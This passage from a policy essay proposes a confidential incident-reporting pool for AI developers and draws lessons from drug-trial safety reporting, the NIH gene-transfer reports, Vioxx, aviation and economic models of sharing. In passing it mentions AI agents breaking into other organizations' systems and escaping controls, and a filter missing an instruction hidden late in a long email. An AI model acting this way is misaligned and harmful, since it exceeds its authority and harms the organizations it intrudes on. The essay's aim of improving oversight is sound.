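| --- | --- | --- |
| Privileged | An analysis of an error, written for a patient safety organization | An analysis of why a filter failed, written for the pool |
| Not privileged | The patient's medical record, and other records that exist separately | The conversation, server logs and engineers' earlier emails |
| Available in a criminal case | An analysis that a judge has examined privately and found to contain evidence of a crime, if it matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere | The same |
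| Unaffected | Required reports to FDA | Required reports to California, New York or the EU |

A hospital can't make an ordinary record, such as a medical chart, privileged by sending a copy to a patient safety organization. But the boundary between a protected analysis and an ordinary record has caused disputes. *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* (Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville, 2024) argues that courts and litigants misunderstand the Act. A hospital that can't predict how a court will rule may write its analyses as if the other side in a lawsuit will read them.

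AI developers cannot use the Act, because it covers health care providers. They could copy its structure in a contract, but a contract among developers cannot bind a court or a customer who sues.

### Regulators

The FTC has already demanded the kind of information that an incident pool would hold. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The 50-page demand to each company covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its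 models' design.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and an incident report could help it prove deception. If A advertises that its assistant "blocks malicious instructions" while telling rivals that the filter often misses them, the FTC could cite the report as evidence that the advertising is misleading.

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the 2026 incidents in which their agents broke into other organizations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and that fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers these incidents (Constantin,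 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Both companies had published accounts of their incidents. Google and Meta, which confirmed theirs only after press reports, are not named as targets of either inquiry, though the FTC plans to send demands to more organizations. The difference may reflect how serious the incidents were, or how much regulators knew about them. But a lawyer at another developer could easily conclude that publishing an account of an incident makes an investigation more likely.

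The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties or legal liability. It also worries that sharing could trigger a duty to report. That worry is realistic in California, where developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If developer A tells rivals on May 3 that an agent has escaped its controls, it could not credibly claim to the state later that it discovered the incident on June 1. A's warning may also lead developer B to search its own records, find a similar incident and face its own deadline.

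This is a weak reason for silence when a company clearly has to report the incident to the state anyway. It matters more in doubtful cases, where the company may avoid writing anything that makes the incident look reportable. Drug sponsors avoid the problem by sending the same safety report to FDA and to investigators, so sharing it creates no new duty. AI developers could likewise use one form for the government and the pool whenever an incident meets the legal definition of a reportable one.

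The 2015 cybersecurity law bars federal and state agencies from using the threat information that companies share with the federal government under the law to regulate those companies' lawful activities. A similar clause for AI would let an agency use a pool report to warn other developers but not to fine the developer that sent it. The agency could still investigate the incident using other evidence.

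### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company that tells a rival the secret without a promise of confidentiality usually loses legal protection for it.

Suppose A's filter reads only the first 4,000 words of each email to save money, and the attacker put the instruction after that point. The word limit fully explains the failure, but reporting it would also reveal how A keeps its filter cheap, and an attacker who saw the report would know where to hide the next instruction. A report about corrupted training data could reveal just as much, because it might show where A gets its data.

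The Forum designed its agreement to protect members' intellectual property, but B's engineers can't forget what they have read. If B releases a similar filter a year later, A may suspect copying, and B may struggle to prove that it had the idea independently.

Developers can avoid most of this by describing a test instead of a safeguard. If A tells B to "try putting the instruction near the end of a very long email," B can find the same weakness without learning A's limit. This works less well if the flaw appears only in an unusual design, because the test may reveal the design.

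The FDA can examine rival companies' trial files because it generally keeps unpublished files from the public and competitors. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization can face criminal charges. Once a drug application is publicly known, the agency may publish a summary of selected safety data if a specific issue needs public discussion. After approving a drug, it releases much more safety and effectiveness information but still protects manufacturing secrets. A government body for AI could similarly receive the 4,000-word limit from developer A and send the other developers only the test.

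### Users' conversations

Incident records often contain what users wrote. The transcript from the user in distress who died might include a diagnosis, an account of suicidal thoughts and the names of relatives. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers the living people in the transcript, though not the user who died, and gives extra protection to health information. In the US, a developer that shared conversations after promising in its privacy policy not to could face an FTC case for deception.

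Under international guidelines for drug trials, investigators report a serious event with the participant's code number instead of a name, and the trial site keeps the list that links codes to names. The sponsor still gets the participant's age, sex, dose, test results and other details it needs. Most of these fit into fixed fields, so the sponsor can decide in advance which ones to send.

A code protects a chatbot user much less, because the conversation itself can identify the person. Suppose a user mentions living in a town of 20,000 people, working as a teacher and having twins. If one resident in 50 is a teacher, 400 people fit the first two details. If one teacher in 100 has twins, about four fit all three. Mentioning a recent knee operation may leave only one. Software that deletes names and phone numbers would miss all of these details.

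In 2006, AOL made the mistake of releasing about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers. Reporters at *The New York Times* identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches.

Removing more text from a conversation can also remove the evidence of what went wrong. Whether a chatbot answered a distressed user badly depends on what that person had told it over several weeks, and a short summary may omit the sentence that mattered. The developer could instead rewrite the conversation around an invented user with a different life and run it on the same model version. If the model fails in the same way, the developer can share the invented version. If it doesn't, the original details may have been part of the cause, and someone outside the company may need to read them.

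The U.S. Code treats patient safety organizations as business associates under the health privacy law HIPAA, meaning outside firms that handle records on a hospital's behalf, and counts their safety work as part of the hospital's own operations. Hospitals can therefore generally send them patient records without asking each patient. An AI developer could hire an outside reviewer on similar terms, if its privacy policy and customer contracts allowed it. The reviewer would read the real conversations and send the developer's rivals only the findings.

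### The bapineuzumab leak

Outside reviewers can also leak, and the most expensive known leak from a drug trial involved the chair of its safety committee, Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan. Between 2006 and 2008, the drug companies Elan and Wyeth tested bapineuzumab in people with Alzheimer's disease. According to the appeals court's opinion in Justia (2017), a hedge fund manager named Mathew Martoma arranged paid consultations with doctors who knew about the disease, including two working on the trial.

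The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued both men. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* alleges that from at least 2007 Gilman called Martoma after committee meetings, sometimes within three hours, to tell him about side effects. On July 13, 2008, two days after the committee discussed the completed trial's safety results, the two men spoke for more than an hour and 40 minutes. Gilman was going to present the trial's results at a conference, so Elan then briefed him on how well the drug had worked. He passed that on to Martoma too, starting around July 17.

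In just over a week, the hedge funds sold more than $960 million of Elan and Wyeth securities. The companies announced the disappointing results on July 29, and by the end of the next day Elan's shares had fallen about 42% and Wyeth's almost 12%. The trades made or saved the funds about $275 million. SEC (2012) announced that Gilman had agreed to pay more than $234,000 and cooperate with the agency, and that prosecutors had agreed not to charge him. A jury convicted Martoma, and the appeals court upheld the conviction despite finding an error in the jury instructions (FindLaw, *US v. Martoma*, 2018).

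Gilman's contract with Elan and the committee's guidelines both required confidentiality. The firm that arranged the consultations had trained him on securities law and barred him from discussing the drug, but he and Martoma told the firm that they were discussing other things. An AI pool should therefore ban its reviewers from all paid work for investors, rather than only from discussing certain topics, because payments are easier to check than what is said on a phone call. It should also ban them from trading in members' shares.

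These precautions matter more as AI developers go public. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion and that SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, had raised $75 billion in June. A serious incident could move Anthropic's share price more than Microsoft's, because Microsoft earns most of its money from other products.

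US law prohibits people who owe a duty of confidence from trading on important information that the public doesn't have. If A's warning went to 20 people at each of five rivals, 100 people would have to avoid trading A's shares. Some of the rivals may themselves own shares in A. Amazon and Google, for example, invested in Anthropic before it went public. US rules restrict what a listed company may tell its shareholders privately, but exempt disclosures to recipients who agree to keep the information confidential. The pool's contract could include that promise and require members to keep warnings away from staff who manage investments.

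Publishing the warning removes the insider's advantage, and sometimes the law requires it. A company listed in the US must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. Investors can also sue a company for staying silent. In 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed private data of up to 500,000 users of its social network, and didn't disclose it for months. Staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Investors sued after the news came out, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, settled for $350 million in 2024.

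### What drafting can fix

| Barrier | What developers could do now | What needs legislation | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawsuits | Report facts and suspicions without judging fault, and add a disclaimer | A privilege that keeps the analysis out of court | Lawsuits based on logs and other original records |
| Regulators | Use one form for the government and the pool when an incident is reportable | A ban on using pool reports to punish the sender | Investigations based on other evidence |
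| Trade secrets | Describe a test instead of the safeguard, and limit use by contract | Secrecy rules for any new body that current law doesn't cover | Engineers who cannot forget a rival's design |
| Privacy | Share invented conversations that reproduce the failure | In some places, permission for outside reviewers to read the originals | Failures that depend on details which identify the user |
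| Securities law | Ban trading, record who reads each report, and publish early | Probably nothing | People willing to break the rules |

Under existing law, developers could therefore send each other a plain description of an attack with little risk. They would need Congress to pass new legislation mainly so that they could explain frankly why a safeguard failed.

### Evidence for injured people

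A privilege would protect A partly by keeping evidence from people its products injure. Suppose a chatbot explains a method of suicide to a user in distress, who then dies. Two months earlier, the developer had told the pool that the same version had done this in 12 other conversations, and that it would fix the problem in the next release. That report could be the family's best evidence, because it proves that the developer knew about the problem.

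A privilege like the hospitals' would withhold from the family only the analysis written for the pool. They could still demand the transcript, the engineers' notes and any earlier complaints from users. This is a better defense of a privilege than the argument that the family loses nothing because the developer would never have written the report without one. That argument is only partly convincing, because engineers have to record failures in order to fix them.

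But a hospital patient can usually obtain a medical record and knows who provided the treatment. The family may not know that the 12 other conversations exist. The developer holds all of them and may delete them on its normal schedule. It could also limit its most candid discussion to documents addressed to the pool.

Congress could reduce these problems by excluding basic facts from the privilege, such as how many earlier incidents the developer knew about, when it learned of them and which versions were involved. It could also require developers to preserve records of every incident they report and to give injured users or their families their own transcripts. This narrower privilege would reassure fewer lawyers, but it would still protect the sentence about the neglected filter.

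## Why a developer would report, and what keeps reports honest

Even with full legal protection, a developer could lose by reporting an incident, because the report would embarrass the developer and mainly help its rivals. Premise 5 of the argument from analogy is that developers would report promptly and truthfully anyway. Companies and researchers running drug trials have often failed to do so, even when they had a duty to report.

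### Five developers with one report each

Suppose each of five developers has one incident it could report. A report harms the developer that makes it by 3 units, through bad publicity, and benefits each of the four rivals by 1 unit, because they can fix the same weakness before anyone exploits it. If all five report, each developer gains 4 units from the others' reports and loses 3 from its own, for a net gain of 1. But if developer A kept quiet while the others reported, its net gain would be 4.

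| Rivals that report | A reports | A stays silent, and anyone may read the reports | A stays silent, and only contributors may read them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

If anyone may read the reports, A gets 3 more by staying silent, whatever its rivals do. The same is true for the other four, so nobody reports and everyone gets 0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

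Giving contributors exclusive access to the pool helps, but only if nearly every developer takes part. If all four of A's rivals report, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by staying silent, so it reports. If two developers refuse to join, each of the other three loses 1 by reporting, so nobody reports.

Such a pool also needs a rule for a developer with no incidents. Shutting it out would punish the safest company, so the pool would have to accept a statement that there was nothing to report. But a developer hiding a leak can make the same statement, or report something trivial to keep its access.

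Making reports compulsory changes the table only if someone can detect and punish developers that stay silent. A developer then compares the 3 it saves by keeping quiet with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. The penalty has to exceed 6 if a regulator catches half of all silent developers, and 60 if it catches one in 20.

The five companies would face this choice every month, which also gives them a reason to report. If rivals noticed A's silence at once and all reporting stopped for good, A would gain 3 in the first month and lose 1 in every later month. By the fifth month it would be worse off than if it had kept reporting. But this works only if rivals notice the silence, and from outside, a developer that hides a leak looks the same as one that had none.

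### What economists found about sharing security information

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, studied a similar problem among companies that could warn each other about computer break-ins. In their model, each of two companies decides how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge saves the recipient a dollar of its own spending.

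Suppose two companies would each spend $100,000 on security if they worked alone. If both share half of what they learn, each can get the same security for about $67,000, because it receives the equivalent of another $33,000 from the other. If the first company then stops sharing, the second must spend $100,000 again. The first still receives half of what the second learns, so it can cut its own spending to $50,000. The second company has the same incentive to stop sharing, and if both stop, each spends $100,000 again.

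Gordon and colleagues proved that when two companies can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. Their proof leaves out embarrassment and the risk that a break-in at one company will send customers to the other, which give real companies further reasons to stay silent.

Enforced sharing always lowers the companies' costs in this model, but it doesn't always make them more secure. In one numerical example, the chance of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194% because the company spends less on its own security. Customers whose files leak would not share in the company's savings. An AI pool could similarly tempt its members to test less and rely on their rivals' warnings.

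As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues considered charging each company for the other's losses and paying it a fixed subsidy. A company that has to pay for its rival's break-ins has a reason to warn the rival. But someone must be able to verify the losses, and they called for more formal auditing of what members of security-sharing groups report. The limited evidence they had suggested that members of the American groups were sharing very little.

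Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more hopeful because their model includes how customers respond. In the model, a company suffers "leakage costs" when it shares, for example when a report reaches a competitor or the press. But sharing also improves security, which attracts customers, and it softens price competition. If these gains are large enough, companies share some information voluntarily, especially when their products are close substitutes. A company that commits to sharing first can also lead the other to share. Even then, they share less than would be best for society, and Gal-Or and Ghose acknowledge that they assumed companies would tell the truth.

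The two models differ mainly on whether sharing wins customers. For AI developers, that probably depends on the incident. A jailbreak that works on every chatbot embarrasses no company in particular, which may be why members of the Frontier Model Forum are willing to exchange jailbreaks. But if one developer's email assistant leaks files and its rivals' assistants don't, reporting the leak could send its customers to those rivals.

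### The gene transfer reports that never arrived

For years, NIH ran something close to a pool for trials of gene transfer, an experimental treatment that adds genes to a patient's cells. Investigators had to report every serious adverse event to NIH immediately, whether or not the treatment seemed to have caused it. An NIH advisory committee heard about the events at public meetings, so rival companies could learn of them. The FDA also received safety reports, but it generally had to keep them confidential.

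Reporting to NIH was a condition of NIH funding. The duty covered trials that NIH funded and trials at institutions that received NIH funds for recombinant DNA research, according to NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000). That included most gene transfer research, but not all. The rules also covered companies collaborating with such institutions, according to BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group.

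In September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania injected Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, with a corrective gene carried by an adenovirus, a disabled cold virus. He died four days later. The investigators immediately reported his death to NIH, which then asked researchers who had used adenoviruses in trials to send in their safety data.

The replies described 691 serious adverse events in 93 trials, The Cancer Letter (2000) reported. NIH had never seen 652 of them. Researchers had properly reported only the other 39, or under 6%, according to *GENE THERAPY*, a California Healthline news summary from that February.

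Amy Patterson, who ran the NIH office that received the reports, told the Senate that most of the 652 events came from the patients' underlying diseases, from other treatments such as chemotherapy, or from known effects such as fever (Patterson, 2000, *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D*). But many of the late reports didn't explain why a patient had died, so NIH had lost the chance to look into those deaths when they happened.

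Some researchers said they thought the duty to report had ended when the NIH committee lost its power to approve trials, although NIH's letters to them had stated it plainly. Others admitted that disclosure can "shake investor confidence" in a gene therapy company. According to California Healthline, bioethicist LeRoy Walters told senators that researchers had stopped taking the committee seriously.

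NIH could impose a severe penalty by withdrawing an institution's funding for all recombinant DNA research, not just for the trial in question. But it had little means of noticing when an institution failed to report. The FDA did not formally agree until December 1999 to tell NIH every week about the reports it had received, which gave NIH a list to check against its own. In terms of the payoff example, the penalty was far above 3, but until then the chance of being caught was close to zero.

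Some sponsors reported events but tried to keep them from the public. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) describes an investigator who asked NIH to treat a patient's death as confidential. Patterson said sponsors were avoiding public access by labeling their reports proprietary. After Gelsinger died, the drug company Schering-Plough confirmed that three liver cancer patients treated in the same way had suffered serious side effects, but its spokesman would not disclose the details, according to a news report republished by IATP, an agricultural policy institute. We don't know whether those details would have changed the Pennsylvania trial.

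NIH's working group recommended in July 2000 that serious adverse events should not count as trade secrets. It also wanted a standing group of experts to look for trends in the reports, and most members wanted NIH and the FDA to agree on one set of reporting rules. Some members objected that the FDA's narrower criteria didn't suit such a new field. In December, NIH nevertheless proposed to limit its definition to unexpected events that the treatment might have caused, and to use the FDA's deadlines.

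As the field matured, gene transfer received less special oversight. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) recommended limiting the committee's public reviews to selected trials. In 2019 NIH stopped collecting safety reports from gene transfer trials and left them to the FDA. Three years later, the developers of gene therapies for Duchenne muscular dystrophy needed two academic doctors to bring them together to compare their cases.

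The gene transfer researchers sent too few reports, while the cancer drug sponsors sent the FDA too many, partly out of what an FDA official, in the interview published by WCG, called "anxiety over not reporting something." One likely reason for the difference is that the FDA keeps such reports confidential, whereas NIH discussed them in public, where investors and competitors could hear. Another may be that company safety departments are better at paperwork than busy doctors. An AI pool would probably also receive too few reports, because its readers would include the companies best able to take advantage of an embarrassing one.

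### Fialuridine and rofecoxib

Someone can also report a problem on time but attribute it to the wrong cause. In 1993, NIH doctors were testing fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, on 15 people. Seven developed liver failure. Five died, and two survived after liver transplants.

In earlier, shorter trials, some patients had developed liver problems or died, and investigators had attributed this to hepatitis or other illnesses. Liver enzymes rise when hepatitis flares up and can also rise when the immune system starts to clear the virus, so investigators could mistake a warning sign for evidence that the drug was working. The damage sometimes appeared weeks after patients had stopped taking the drug. When FDA reviewers later examined all the trials together, they concluded that fialuridine might have caused some of the earlier cases. The Institute of Medicine also reviewed the trials and did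 not find the investigators negligent.

The fialuridine doctors worked for the government and had no drug to sell, so having someone other than the seller judge the cause would not have been enough. They also needed someone to compare cases across trials and, ideally, a group of similar patients who weren't taking the drug.

Congressman Henry Waxman raised the same problem about gene transfer. He accused NIH of failing to follow up the deaths of 38 patients in a Houston cancer trial, 75% of the participants by his count. According to California Healthline, NIH replied that it had reviewed the reports in detail and found no sign that gene therapy was responsible. A death rate of 75% may be normal among people with advanced cancer, but nobody can tell by reading the reports one at a time.

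An AI developer could make this mistake in good faith when a user in distress dies after talking to its chatbot. The user's distress offers a ready explanation, as hepatitis did. A reviewer who saw similar conversations from several developers would be more likely to notice that the chatbot had made things worse.

Merck, which sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx, did have a say in how the drug's trial results were explained. VIGOR, a trial published in 2000, compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people. The article reported 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and four in the naproxen group. *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* cites the article as a notable example of obscured risk because it presented naproxen as protecting the heart.

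VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results alone couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The article also left out three more heart attacks in the rofecoxib group, which happened after the cut-off date for heart problems. The cut-off for stomach problems, where rofecoxib did better, was a month later. With all 20 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group included, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference, far more than aspirin prevents.

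Merck said it had set the cut-off in advance. The FDA had the full figures by early 2001, but the journal's editors did not publish their concern about the missing cases until December 2005. By then Merck had withdrawn the drug, after a trial against placebo showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Harms missing from published studies

VIGOR's consequences were unusual, but other published studies also left out harms. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 evaluations of how completely researchers report harms. In the typical comparison, 46% of published accounts contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of unpublished accounts of the same studies. A reader who relied only on the published versions would typically have missed 64% of the adverse events.

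The same companies and researchers often wrote both versions, so they had recorded the harms and then left them out of the journal article, which is the version most doctors would read. Some of these omissions were probably innocent, because journal articles are short and authors may drop harms to save space.

A 2007 US law requires many trials to post their results in a public registry, usually within a year of finishing. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared 202 trials that had both a registry entry and a journal article. The registry gave all serious adverse events for each treatment group in 99% of the trials, compared with 63% for the articles. This is some evidence that the registry's form helps those who fill it in to report fully, but the comparison leaves out trials that posted nothing, so it doesn't show how many obey the law.

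A form with fixed fields also makes people report zeros. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, a recent check of 45 trials, found that 12 stated in the registry that there were no serious adverse events, but only four did so in their articles. An AI developer that leaves a section blank can later call it an oversight, but one that writes "0 leaks" has made a false statement if an inspector finds six.

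In the same 45 trials, however, articles mentioned deaths more often than registry entries did (27 trials against 20). Deaths were scattered across several sections of the registry entries, so a reporting form for AI developers should ask for them in one place.

### Six safeguards

These failures suggest six safeguards, none of which worked well alone.

| Safeguard | What went wrong without it | How far it has worked | What it would require of AI developers |
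| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A legal duty to report | Members of security-sharing groups could keep quiet without breaking any rule | Poorly when nobody checked: NIH received 39 of 691 events | A signed statement every month, including zeros |
| Someone other than the seller judges the cause | The VIGOR article credited naproxen with protecting the heart | Partly: the fialuridine doctors had nothing to sell and still blamed the disease | Reporting an incident if a customer or outside reviewer suspects the system, even if the developer disagrees |
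| Access to raw records | Readers of the VIGOR article didn't know about three heart attacks | Well for the FDA, which had the full figures years before the journal's readers | Keeping logs for a fixed period and letting reviewers read them |
| Inspection | NIH relied on reminder letters | The FDA found serious failures at the University of Pennsylvania and closed seven trials, but only after a death | Letting inspectors compare reports with complaints and logs |
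| Penalties | Reporting could frighten investors, while silence cost nothing | NIH's threat to withdraw funding did little while silence went unnoticed | Accepting fines large enough to outweigh the gain from silence, given the chance of being caught |
| Fixed deadlines | "Immediately" set no date after which a report was late | The FDA's 15-day limit is clear, but it starts only when the sponsor decides that an event qualifies | A short first report within days of suspecting a problem, and the cause later |

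The University of Pennsylvania case shows that inspection can find failures that reports miss. The investigators reported Gelsinger's death immediately, but the FDA found that his health should have kept him out of the trial, according to The Cancer Letter. His father told senators that the family had not been fully informed about liver problems in earlier patients. A prompt report of the death could not have revealed either failure.

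Deadlines have to leave time for the analysis that the Frontier Model Forum wants without letting a developer put off reaching a conclusion. After Gelsinger's death, NIH proposed a compromise limit of 15 calendar days from the event itself, according to *NIH* (2000), a newsletter article for research staff. An AI developer may not learn of a leak for weeks, so its deadline would have to start when any employee first suspects one. The developer could leave the cause blank at first and fill it in later.

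### Who decides what to look for

AI developers hold the logs and choose what to monitor, whereas in a drug trial a written protocol specifies which tests investigators do and when. A developer that never searches its logs for leaked files will find few leaks and can truthfully report zero. Penalties for underreporting can make this worse, because a developer that finds ten leaks and reports nine risks a fine that it could have avoided by not looking.

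Regulators can deal with this by requiring monitoring as well as reporting. In March 2000, US health officials announced that the FDA would require sponsors to submit their monitoring plans and would check that sponsors followed them, as NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2000) records. AI developers could file similar plans, stating which sessions they log, which failures their software searches for, and how often a person checks the results.

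Inspectors would still need a way to find what a developer has missed or hidden. Reading a random sample of sessions would not work for rare harms. If developer A had six leaks in 20 million sessions, a sample of 10,000 sessions would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of them.

Customer complaints are a better starting point for estimating how many leaks a developer fails to report. Suppose customers send the pool ten confirmed complaints about leaks from A's assistant, and A's own reports cover only four of them. That suggests A reports about 40% of its leaks, so if it has reported 20 in all, the true number is around 50. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

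The estimate is rough because there are so few complaints, and it assumes that A is equally likely to report a leak whether or not a customer noticed it. A is probably more likely to report the leaks customers complain about, because it knows someone else has seen them. The true number would then be higher than 50.

Inspectors could also pose as ordinary customers, trigger a known failure in test accounts and check whether it appears in the developer's next report. This would test the developer's monitoring and honesty together without exposing anyone's private files.

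Two recent reviews by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, show why a company's own account needs checking. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. In November, it judged that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating. In both cases, outsiders with access to internal information found something important that the company had missed or understated, though neither review concerned deployment incidents.

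But such reviews require the company's consent, and a developer with more to hide could refuse. An inspector for an AI pool would therefore need a right of access and the right to tell a regulator what it found, even if the details had to stay secret.

### Voluntary reports or compulsion

The best-known argument for voluntary reporting without blame comes from aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Without these reports, only the people in the cockpit would know about many of the near misses, so punishing those who report them would mainly discourage reporting.

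The same argument applies to a near miss at an AI developer, such as the wire transfer that a bank clerk stopped, because the developer may be the only one able to explain what its agent did. In the payoff example, suppose confidentiality and a promise not to punish reduce the loss from filing a report from 3 to 0.5. If only contributors may read the reports, A then gains by reporting if at least one rival also reports. With a loss of 3, it gained only if all four did.

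But aviation does not rely on voluntary reports for accidents. Airlines must notify the government immediately, and the promise not to punish excludes accidents and crimes. NASA's reports also come from individuals, who want to keep their licenses but don't lose customers by admitting a mistake. A promise not to fine developer A would not stop customers from leaving after they read that its assistant leaked their files. Under a voluntary system, developers can therefore be expected to report serious incidents less often than minor ones.

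Mandatory reporting has its own weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond, and NIH's experience supports this. NIH had no standing group to look for trends in the reports it did receive, so its working group recommended one. The Forum also wants companies to help define what they must report. Companies know their systems best, but they would also be helping to decide which incidents a regulator could punish them for.

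AI developers could follow aviation by combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. They would have to report incidents that caused serious harm, and would face penalties if they didn't. They could report near misses and minor failures voluntarily, and a regulator could not use those reports to punish them. Engineers could also be allowed to report near misses directly to an outside body, as pilots do, without needing approval from someone worried about sales.

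Developers would then have a reason to describe a serious incident as a near miss, so an outsider would have to decide which it was. A developer should lose its protection if it reports a problem only after a customer or journalist has found it.
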